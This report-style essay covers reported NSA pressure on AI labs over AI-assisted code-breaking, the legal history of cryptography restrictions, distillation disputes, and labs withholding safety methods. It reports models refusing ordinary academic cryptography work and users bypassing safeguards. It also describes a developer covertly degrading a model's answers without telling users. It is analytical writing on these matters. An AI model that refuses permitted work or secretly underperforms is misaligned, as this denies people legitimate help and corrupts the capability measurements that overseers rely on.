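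Reuters described the proposals on December 6 in a story that Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters cited two anonymous sources familiar with the matter.

According to these sources, people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work might need a US security clearance. The government normally grants clearances only to American citizens, after a background check, and can prosecute holders who leak secrets. Employees of private companies often need a clearance to work on government contracts. Reuters noted that the United States has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

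The NSA was also considering a requirement that it be the first to see any significant finding from AI-backed code-breaking. A strict version would stop developers from telling a product's maker or independent cryptographers at the same time as the government.

The remaining proposal would limit how far customers can use commercial AI models to search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced such restrictions on December 5. University cryptographers use these models too, so the proposal could affect researchers outside AI companies.

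The sources said the NSA had shared its proposals with the companies. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant them as formal requirements, how widely they would apply, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them.

Reuters' sources described rules under consideration and pauses that the NSA had requested, but some later accounts made the plans sound more settled. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, wrote that the agency "intends to require" clearances. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) described a directive that would cut off academic researchers' access to AI tools for encryption research. It also pointed out that the NSA's legal authority to impose such restrictions was unclear.

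### The pauses at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request.

| Company | Reported start of the pause | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2026 | One of Reuters' unnamed sources |
| Google | November 2026 | Reuters' unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | By November 30, 2026 | A report that day in The Information, a technology news outlet; Reuters gave no starting date |

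Wheatley dates OpenAI's pause to November, which fits the report in The Information. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports*, notes that Reuters was the first to report Google's pause.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to stop, but says it is unclear whether all of them did. *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, by the University of Michigan cryptographer Grubbs (2026), summarizes a narrower account from the Financial Times, in which the NSA asked the companies to pause and to confine further work to small teams cooperating with the agency.

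VandeHei traces the request to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, this "spooked" the NSA.

The reported dates suggest that a pause at one company achieves little by itself. If they are right, OpenAI reproduced Anthropic's withheld result in November, during Anthropic's pause.

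The NSA replied on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It said it was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people. But DiMolfetta points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) that the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

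OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast on December 6 that code-breaking research is a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how companies do it and "who sees what when". This is some evidence that OpenAI participated willingly, though a company that depends on the government's goodwill has reasons to express support.

### Why a government might restrict the work

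The main argument for limits is that a leak cannot be undone. If someone steals a practical method for breaking a widely used cipher, every system that still relies on that cipher becomes a target, and replacing the cipher everywhere can take a decade or more. A government might reasonably accept losing a good deal of research to avoid a small chance of such a theft.

Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the American companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, according to VandeHei, who adds that the companies are responsible for their own security. A method could be stolen before anyone decides to publish it, because it is already in researchers' notes, the model's logs and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Pausing the research keeps the companies from creating more material to steal while they improve their security.

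Clearances would reduce this risk by excluding some people whom a foreign service could pressure or bribe, and by giving everyone else a strong legal reason to keep quiet. But secrets have still leaked despite clearances. Edward Snowden was a cleared contractor when he leaked NSA documents, and the EternalBlue exploit also leaked from the NSA. Clearances also don't prevent outsiders from breaking into the company's computers.

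Limits on customers have a different justification, which is that a company can keep its own results secret and still sell a model that would help a stranger rediscover them. Anthropic's published attack on HAWK took about 60 hours and $100,000, so a well-funded attacker could afford many such attempts. If the company blocks requests for this kind of research, the attacker has to use a weaker model or steal a stronger one.

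### Foreign researchers and lost time

Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies could do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. If he is right, American rules can protect only against leaks from American laboratories.

The worked example earlier in the report can show how much this matters. Suppose that attackers have a 3% chance each month of obtaining a method, with one percentage point from theft from American companies and two from foreign research. Limits that stopped all theft would cut the expected exposure over an 18-month migration from 1.4 months to 1.0. But if the limits also slowed the migration by four months, perhaps because fewer experts could advise on it, exposure would be slightly higher than without them. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the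 limits are worthwhile if theft is the main danger and the migration stays on schedule, and harmful if foreign discovery is likely and defenders depend on the experts the limits exclude.

One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause used up about two thirds of the lead. That probably overstates the loss, because the companies stopped only one kind of research and kept developing their models. A 90-day lead in general ability may also not mean a 90-day lead in code-breaking. Still, the same source said leading American companies were at a virtual standstill just when longstanding algorithms needed the most attention.

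The clearance proposal would be especially disruptive because AI companies employ foreign experts around the world. The companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve the work for American staff. Reuters' other source said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work, so that they could no longer read it. Some of the people best able to assess a weakness would probably leave the project, and they could take what they remember to an employer in another country.

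Castro (2026) wrote *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Castro argues that limiting researchers' ability to find vulnerabilities could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Attackers can exploit a weakness that defenders don't know about, and defenders can replace a weak cipher in time only if someone tells them it is weak.

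Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks restrictions on using AI models for cryptography could be a catastrophe for public research in the field. Colleagues told Grubbs that models were refusing ordinary academic work that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. On December 8, while Grubbs was writing, Anthropic announced sweeping new limits on using its models for cryptography. Grubbs's larger fear is that the NSA could gain, without having to fight for it, the control over independent research that it has sought at various times for half a century.

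These refusals are the best evidence so far of harm to defenders, although a few colleagues' experiences don't show how common such refusals are. A professor testing a new cipher has to attack it, as a spy would. Developers could vet cryptographers as they already vet security testers, but if the government allowed access only to Americans with security clearances, most of the world's academic cryptographers would not qualify.

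Soghoian also doubts that the NSA should control the results. Soghoian told Reuters, in remarks that Wheatley quotes, that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the agency. A first look at the results would give the agency its greatest information advantage over outsiders.

### Shafi Goldwasser's argument

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor and co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, won the 2012 Turing Award for work on the theoretical foundations of cryptography. In a December 4 Fortune article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argued for caution about disclosure but against slowing the research. The article appeared two days before Reuters reported the proposed rules, so she was not responding to their details.

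Goldwasser concludes that, on the available evidence, the mathematical foundations of the digital world are not crumbling. She cites the US agencies' assessment and the astronomical resources that Anthropic's lattice attack would need. She adds that Anthropic's research did not improve known attacks that run on ordinary computers against mainstream lattice schemes, or weaken schemes based on unstructured lattices.

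She then argues that people should welcome such findings. Cryptographers have always improved their methods by attacking them, and AI gives them a new tool to test old assumptions and design stronger systems. It might also help them discover fundamental limits on what it takes to break a cipher. Those limits would be more valuable to defenders than any single attack, because defenders could choose key sizes with a known margin against future improvements in attacks. She thinks confidence in a cipher should come from how well it withstands scrutiny and how easily its users can change it, rather than from an absence of attacks.

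Goldwasser distinguishes "exercising caution in the disclosure of scientific discoveries" from slowing discovery itself. She supports caution, calling responsible disclosure essential when a finding could threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to assess it and protect themselves. She also welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She opposes slowing discovery because modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open inquiry, independent review and determined attacks by other researchers. She also argues that slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries from doing the same work, since nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories.

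Goldwasser expects more attacks, and her advice follows from that. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she recommends combining quantum-resistant methods based on different mathematics, adding other layers of protection, and building systems whose encryption is easy to change. She also wants more investment in everything from education and research to the software that puts cryptography into use. For data that organizations have to process, she points to homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, and to hardware that restricts access during sensitive work.

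Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption products, as Fortune disclosed. Most practical homomorphic encryption relies on lattices, so the company benefits if customers keep trusting lattice-based encryption. This is a reason to check her reassurance about lattices against other sources, and the independent cryptographers in CIRG reached a similar conclusion about the resources the attack requires. Her financial interest matters less to whether research should continue, since more research could also produce attacks that hurt the company.

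Because discovery and disclosure are separate, a government can keep a dangerous method secret without stopping the search for others. In practice, though, any undisclosed discovery can be stolen. Officials who favor a pause could accept all of Goldwasser's points about science and still think that the companies' security is not yet good enough. Her argument would then support a short pause that ends when the companies meet a clear security target. The reports of the 2026 pauses mention no such target and no end date.

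### The ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026

The government had already tried a broad restriction in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* reports that the ban covered Americans abroad as well as citizens of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, America's closest intelligence partners.

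Accounts of the cause differ. Chomsky links it to a controlled test in which Mythos 5 got into almost all of the NSA's systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had reported this result. Some social media posts misreported the test as AI hacking the NSA, and SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* corrected them. Unofficial sources said the administration turned to export controls after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem and temporarily disable the model.

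The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* gives two other reported reasons: unauthorized people had gained access to restricted models, and users could bypass the safeguards on public ones in limited cases. Some analysts also saw a political quarrel between the administration and Anthropic. These explanations are compatible but call for different remedies. Better access controls, for example, would address the unauthorized access but not the bypassed safeguards.

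Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. An online service can estimate a customer's location, but it can't easily tell a British engineer in New York from an American one. A citizenship restriction therefore ends up applying to everyone unless the company already holds identity documents for each user, including each employee of its business customers.

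Chomsky says the models went offline on June 12, while the Council on Foreign Relations dates the order to June 13. The restrictions were still in force on June 22, so they lasted at least nine days. SAN reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had lost access to Mythos. The institute was running a test with Mythos 5 in July, so the ban had ended for at least one foreign user by then.

Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department strategist who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, thought the ban risked wasting a brief opportunity. The administration had itself planned to let American companies and agencies fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries obtained similar models. Ferren cited estimates that China's best models were three to eight months behind. He thought defenders needed the tools during those months, even if some malicious users got them too. He also reported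 widespread uncertainty in the cybersecurity market.

The direct loss of searching time was probably modest, since a week or two is a small part of even a three-month lead. The lasting harm may be that foreign defenders now have to plan for another sudden cutoff. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Ferren supported tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, but wanted officials to make such decisions openly and consistently.

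The proposed cryptography rules could fail in the same way. If a company can't tell which customers are cleared, or which questions about ciphers are harmless, the simplest way to comply is to refuse every question about ciphers.

### The NSA and academic cryptographers from 1977

The NSA first clashed with academic cryptographers soon after university researchers began to publish serious work in the field. In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that its members might break arms export law by sharing cryptography research with foreigners without a license. The rules then treated encryption as a weapon. Meyer wrote as a private member of the society, and the NSA said it was not behind the letter.

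Martin Hellman of Stanford University, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, was due to present papers with two students at a conference that October. Stanford's lawyers were more confident that they could defend a professor than a student, so Hellman read the papers aloud while the students stood beside him. The government prosecuted nobody. At MIT, the inventors of RSA delayed mailing copies of their paper while lawyers studied the rules. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that it was unconstitutional to require scientists to get a license before publishing cryptographic ideas they had developed privately.

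The NSA then sought researchers' cooperation. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research. Some researchers took part, the agency seldom objected, and the arrangement gradually fell out of use.

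Voluntary review was a small burden on authors as long as the NSA made few demands. In 1989, the agency objected to a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, who had been one of Hellman's two students, and Merkle's employer, Xerox, held it back. Someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online, so one person with a copy who disagreed with the secrecy was enough to end it.

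Mandatory prepublication review in 2026 would differ from the 1981 arrangement mainly in that authors could not refuse it. It might also be easier to enforce, because a few companies control the strongest models, whereas academics in the 1980s needed only paper and a mailing list to do and share their work. But the history suggests that researchers will cooperate more readily if they can appeal decisions and eventually publish.

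### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government stop an inventor from disclosing an invention described in a patent application. If a defense agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office issues a secrecy order, which lasts up to a year and can be renewed. Someone who violates the order can go to prison for up to two years. The inventor can claim compensation. In recent years, more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time, most of them renewals.

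In 1978, the government issued secrecy orders to Davida for a cipher device and to a group of inventors in Seattle, led by Carl Nicolai, for a voice scrambler. Both orders drew public protests, and the government lifted them within months. In 1987, it issued one for a zero-knowledge identification method by three researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute. They had already described the work at conferences, so people around the world knew about the method and the order could not keep it secret. The government soon withdrew it.

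The public doesn't learn about orders that work, so these public cases can't show how often the law has kept a useful cryptographic idea from defenders. In these cases, officials repeatedly misjudged what other people already knew, and an agency deciding whether an AI finding is new could make the same mistake.

### Bernstein v. United States

In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, along with its source code. The State Department told him that he needed an arms export license to do so. Bernstein sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

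In 1996, a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. The judge later ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999 by two votes to one. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend their refusals promptly in court.

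The 1999 *Bernstein* decision doesn't bind other courts, although people often cite it as having settled the matter. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing could take place, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the new rules. *Bernstein*'s reasoning is still influential, and another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech.

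The export controls of that period also did lasting damage to security. American companies shipped products abroad with deliberately short keys, and web software continued to support that weak encryption long after the rules changed. In 2015, researchers showed that the FREAK and Logjam attacks could make some modern browsers and servers use it. Reuters wrote that a clearance requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since those controls.

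### Legal questions about AI-generated results

Each existing legal tool has a gap where an AI developer's private research is concerned.

| Tool | What it covers | Difficulty with an unpublished attack found by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information the government owns, produces or controls | A company's own research normally falls outside it |
| Secrecy order | Inventions in patent applications | A developer that wants secrecy never files one |
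| Export controls | Technology sent abroad or shared with foreign nationals in the United States | They exempt published research |
| Contract terms | Work a company agrees to do for the government | A company can decline the contract |
| Informal request | Whatever the company agrees to | No penalty for refusing, at least officially |

Export controls probably come closest to limiting who may do this research, and they are easier to apply when a developer keeps its work secret. The rules exempt fundamental research, meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish and that they have not agreed to keep secret. A university team that plans to publish an attack can rely on this exemption, but a company that agrees to keep its method secret may lose it and could then need a license to discuss the method with its own foreign staff. The June ban went further by applying export controls to a model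 itself, which SAN describes as unprecedented and legally contested.

The reasoning in *Bernstein* should still help someone who wants to publish an attack that a model discovered. The person publishing is speaking, and readers have an interest in receiving the information, even if a model worked out the mathematics. Courts have generally required the government to meet a very demanding standard to stop publication. An attack that immediately endangered systems used by millions of people might meet that standard, but a theoretical attack like the one on HAWK almost certainly would not.

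It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects running the model. Bernstein had already written Snuffle and wanted to share it, whereas a rule against asking a model to attack a cipher would apply before there was anything to share. The government could argue that it was regulating a powerful tool, much as it regulates laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Researchers could answer that the tool produces only mathematics, and that stopping people from working out an idea effectively stops them from expressing it. No court has settled this question for AI research.

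AI also makes it harder to decide whom the rules would cover. Officials know who needs a clearance when a few mathematicians find an attack, but when a model finds it, the engineers who run the servers, the staff who check logs for misuse and a contractor who reviews the output may all be able to read the method. A model might also produce a significant finding in a customer's session without anyone at the company noticing. A strict first-look rule would then require the company to search its customers' work and send some of it to an intelligence agency.

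A separate problem with the pauses is that a company that stops voluntarily has little reason to sue. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* the same year, it rejected a challenge to government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused their specific injuries. A cryptographer whose request a model refuses would also struggle to show that the government was responsible, because the company could have written the restriction on its own initiative and the evidence that the NSA asked for it may be classified.

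## Keeping methods from competitors, and what that costs safety

AI developers also keep methods from one another without any government asking them to. How much this harms safety depends on what they hold back. Rivals fall behind when a company keeps a faster training method secret. But if the company has found a way to stop models from helping criminals and doesn't share it, rivals' models stay easier to misuse, and outsiders usually can't tell that a remedy exists.

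### Reasons for keeping a method secret

The most obvious reason to keep a method secret is revenue, and this applies to many safety methods too. A model that follows instructions reliably and doesn't fake success on a task is easier to sell. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post that draws on conversations with current and former staff, suggests less direct commercial motives. Corporate customers may pay more for the "only safe lab", and a company with unpublished safety methods could comply before its competitors if regulation tightened.

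A developer may also want to slow a competitor it considers careless. Wasil and colleagues argue that open publication favors incautious developers. Even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to deploy a dangerous model.

Preventing misuse is a separate aim, because it concerns criminals and spies rather than competing companies. A paper that would teach rivals nothing can still bring bad publicity. The forum post gives the example of a company that discovers an effective safeguard but finds it too expensive to use. If it published the safeguard, people would ask why its own products lacked it. Publishing also takes time, and much safety work consists of small engineering improvements that nobody considers worth a paper.

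When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Hiding the text prevented competitors from training on it, but also prevented outside safety researchers from studying it.

Stated motives don't settle much, since a company protecting its revenue can truthfully mention misuse as well. Its behavior is better evidence.

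| Main reason for secrecy | What the developer would probably do |
|---|---|
| Protecting revenue | License the method, or publish it once its products no longer depend on it |
| Slowing a careless competitor | Share with competitors that meet a safety standard |
| Preventing misuse | Share privately with any competitor able to guard the method |
| Avoiding bad publicity | Publish flattering results and hold back unflattering ones from the same kind of test |
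| Saving effort | Hand over rough notes or code if someone else does the writing |

For example, a developer that refuses a confidential exchange with a competitor it trusts is probably not worried mainly about misuse.

### Unpublished safety research

The forum post's author is confident that leading developers keep some safety research internal, but is much less sure why. The author thinks they may do so mostly because of time pressure and because much of the work is only modestly novel.

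Current and former OpenAI employees have given conflicting accounts of how much safety research the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety and that most of their work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said it did publish most of its research on risks to human survival. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to those risks on several projects.

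These accounts may partly describe different work. French-Owen mostly saw teams working on practical problems such as hate speech and bioweapons, while Gao and Adler discussed extinction. Gao also warned that colleagues might feel more pressure. A former policy researcher told the post's author that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution, which fits the publicity motive.

Two Anthropic researchers, one asked in late 2023 and the other in 2025, described more freedom to publish. The first said the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The second said teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

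This evidence is thin because the author spoke to only a handful of people, several of them anonymous, and nobody counted unpublished projects. Former employees may remember a company's refusals to publish best, and current staff have reasons to defend it. The author makes a good case that unpublished safety research exists, but can't show how much there is or whether any of it would have prevented harm.

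The Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). According to the newspaper's account, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher doubted that the company would now release its papers on the transformer, the design behind most language models, including those of Google's competitors.

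The embargo looks like a way to protect revenue, but the reports don't show that it covers safety research specifically. Other decisions are harder to interpret. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to former researchers, DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models. The company may have wanted to avoid bad publicity. But it reportedly also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which would have embarrassed a competitor. It may have feared that the research would be misused, or that OpenAI would retaliate by publishing weaknesses in Google's models.

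Evidence from 2026 shows more about why developers withhold research than about how much they withhold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 repeats a concern from the company's February risk report about "accelerating other AI developers" that might lack comparable safeguards. That concern is a reason to withhold methods for building stronger models, but also to share safety methods, which could supply the missing safeguards.

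Some methods belong to both kinds, however. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models behave as intended, but it also made chatbots commercially successful, and the profits paid for more research into stronger models. A developer could honestly classify such a method as safety research and still have a safety reason to keep it private.

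### The precedent of self-driving cars

Companies that build self-driving cars face a similar choice about whether to share records of crashes and near misses, which could help every manufacturer avoid the same accident. In *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry to find out why companies rarely share these records. Interviewees saw safety knowledge as private and a competitive advantage, rather than as a public good.

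One called data "the new gold" because the first company to solve a problem with it would reach the market first. Some also worried that the way a company collected and labeled its data would reveal how its software worked. The records are expensive to prepare, and sharing them caused political disputes even between teams in the same company.

This is better evidence of motive than the accounts from AI laboratories, because the researchers set out to study the question and heard about the commercial value of secrecy from people in the industry. But interviews can't show how many crashes shared data would have prevented. Self-driving car companies also have a stronger commercial reason to keep safety knowledge secret than AI developers do. They generally have to demonstrate safety before they can operate, so safety knowledge leads directly to sales, while an AI developer can usually release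 a chatbot without comparable approval. If governments began to require proof of safety, AI developers would have more reason to do safety research and also more reason to keep it from competitors.

Sandhaus and colleagues suggest deciding which safety knowledge should be public, building tools that make it easier to share, and helping companies with the cost of preparing it. AI developers could likewise decide what to make public, for example by publishing a description of how a model failed while keeping the training data that fixed it private.

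### Distillation as a threat to ownership

Distillation lets a competitor copy some of a stronger model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The competitor sends the model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. A developer can therefore guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of their commercial value. Just Security points out that the competitor also avoids the computing, engineering and safety costs of developing those abilities.

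In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later told two US senators that Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. The averages are about 670 exchanges per account in the first case and 1,150 in the second. A busy programmer might send as many, so Anthropic has to look for patterns across thousands of accounts.

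In April, the US government accused China of large-scale distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. The agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy (CyberScoop) and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it (KLKN-TV, *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). They also listed the models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

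Caixin Global (2026) summarizes some of the allegations, including one that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. If the allegation is right, Moonshot collected and used the data in a little over five weeks, although Fable 5 had a safeguard against distillation and was offline for at least nine days of that period.

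China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, saying they had no factual or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies' own research reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. It accused the United States of using its security agencies to protect a monopoly, and called American companies' broad geographic restrictions unfair contract terms. It threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, but also offered talks.

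The ministry is right that distillation is common, but its reply doesn't mention fake accounts, and using those to evade a ban differs from learning from an open model that its developer invites others to use. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out that an earlier ministry statement, about Kimi K3, denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. Outsiders can't easily check the American accusations, because the accusing companies own the records of the exchanges.

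According to Caixin Global, American companies lobbied the government instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Trade secret law generally permits reverse engineering, so a developer has to rely heavily on its terms of use. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the benefits of copying might not last as developers got better at detecting it, according to Axios.

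Anthropic has a safety argument for preventing distillation as well as a commercial one. Someone who trains a model on the original's answers could give it abilities close to the original's and release it without the original's safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers, for instance, are separate systems that run alongside the model, so distillation doesn't reproduce them.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

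Anthropic also used a hidden safeguard to try to stop competitors from using Fable 5 to build their own models. It handled suspected distillation openly from the start, by sending the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user. People often mistakenly describe the hidden safeguard as a defense against copying. The Council on Foreign Relations article on the June restrictions, for example, says the safeguard limited users suspected of replicating Anthropic's technology.

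The hidden safeguard applied to requests about building frontier models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful without telling the user. According to the original description, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or change some of its parameters. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

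*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's later explanation of why it had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what gets past it, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with very few false alarms, and release the model sooner.

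Researchers objected almost immediately. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the hidden limits "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the limits strengthened the argument that safety had been an excuse for monopoly. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that users also worried about paying for deliberately poor answers.

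The harm was larger than the small share of affected traffic suggests. A user who got a poor answer about training a model couldn't know whether Fable 5 lacked the ability or Anthropic had weakened it. Even the great majority of users, whose results weren't affected, could therefore suspect that they were. Outside researchers measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research might also have underestimated its ability, and governments and other developers need accurate measurements to judge how dangerous a model is.

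Anthropic's risk assessment lists "undermining R&D" at other AI developers among the things a misaligned model might do. A competitor that noticed Fable 5 giving subtly bad advice could not easily have told whether the cause was misalignment or the hidden safeguard.

Anthropic apologized on June 10, the day after the release, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but made it visible. In its apps, flagged requests now go to an Opus model and the user receives a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the new classifiers. Legitimate users may therefore lose more answers than under the hidden version, but they know when it happens and can use another model.

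Other protections also burden legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that its visible classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, though it expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' traffic with these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, and promised not to train new models on that data.

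The system card gives a safety reason for the restriction on frontier development and adds that using Claude to build competing models already violates the company's terms. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, proposed a test of the safety reason. He argued that a leading developer that wants to slow AI should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Anthropic did the opposite, which fits a commercial motive but also fits a sincere belief that it is more careful than its competitors. Whether Anthropic exempted careful competitors would be more revealing. Its classifiers filter requests by subject, so a competitor with strong safeguards faces the same restriction as one with none.

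### Why competitors share too little

Competitors can fail to exchange safety methods even when they would all gain from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers A and B each have one method that the other lacks. Receiving a method is worth 5 to a developer, because it prevents harm and saves research. Giving one away means losing 2 in effort and sales.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
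| A shares | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A loses 2, B gets 5 |
| A withholds | A gets 5, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

A does better by 2 if it withholds than if it shares, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both withhold and gain nothing, although each would have gained 3 from an exchange.

This changes if an accident at B also hurts A, for example by turning the public against AI, because A then benefits when B is safer. If that benefit exceeds 2, A should give its method away even if B offers nothing in return. Sharing is therefore more attractive for methods that prevent disasters affecting the whole industry than for methods that mainly make one company's product more reliable.

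Repeated exchanges also encourage sharing. Suppose each developer stops sharing forever once it notices the other withholding. A developer that withholds then gains 5 once and nothing afterward, while one that keeps sharing gains 3 every round. Sharing is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 40%. But if the other developer needs two rounds to notice, the required chance rises to about 63%. Withheld safety research is hard to notice, so an exchange is more stable if someone can check that each developer is contributing.

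### How openness affects a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates openness by what developers reveal. He considers openness about safety techniques and goals likely to be beneficial. But openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could have a serious drawback, because it could bring competitors closer together as advanced AI arrives. A developer with a year's lead can spend six months on testing and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind if it did the same, so the developers who win may be those who skip the testing.

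In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about sharing capability findings. Gan models three developers as AI advances from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A developer that reaches the end of this period sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake.

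In the main version, racing developers finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit chosen for their joint benefit would extend that to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't an estimate of the real risk.

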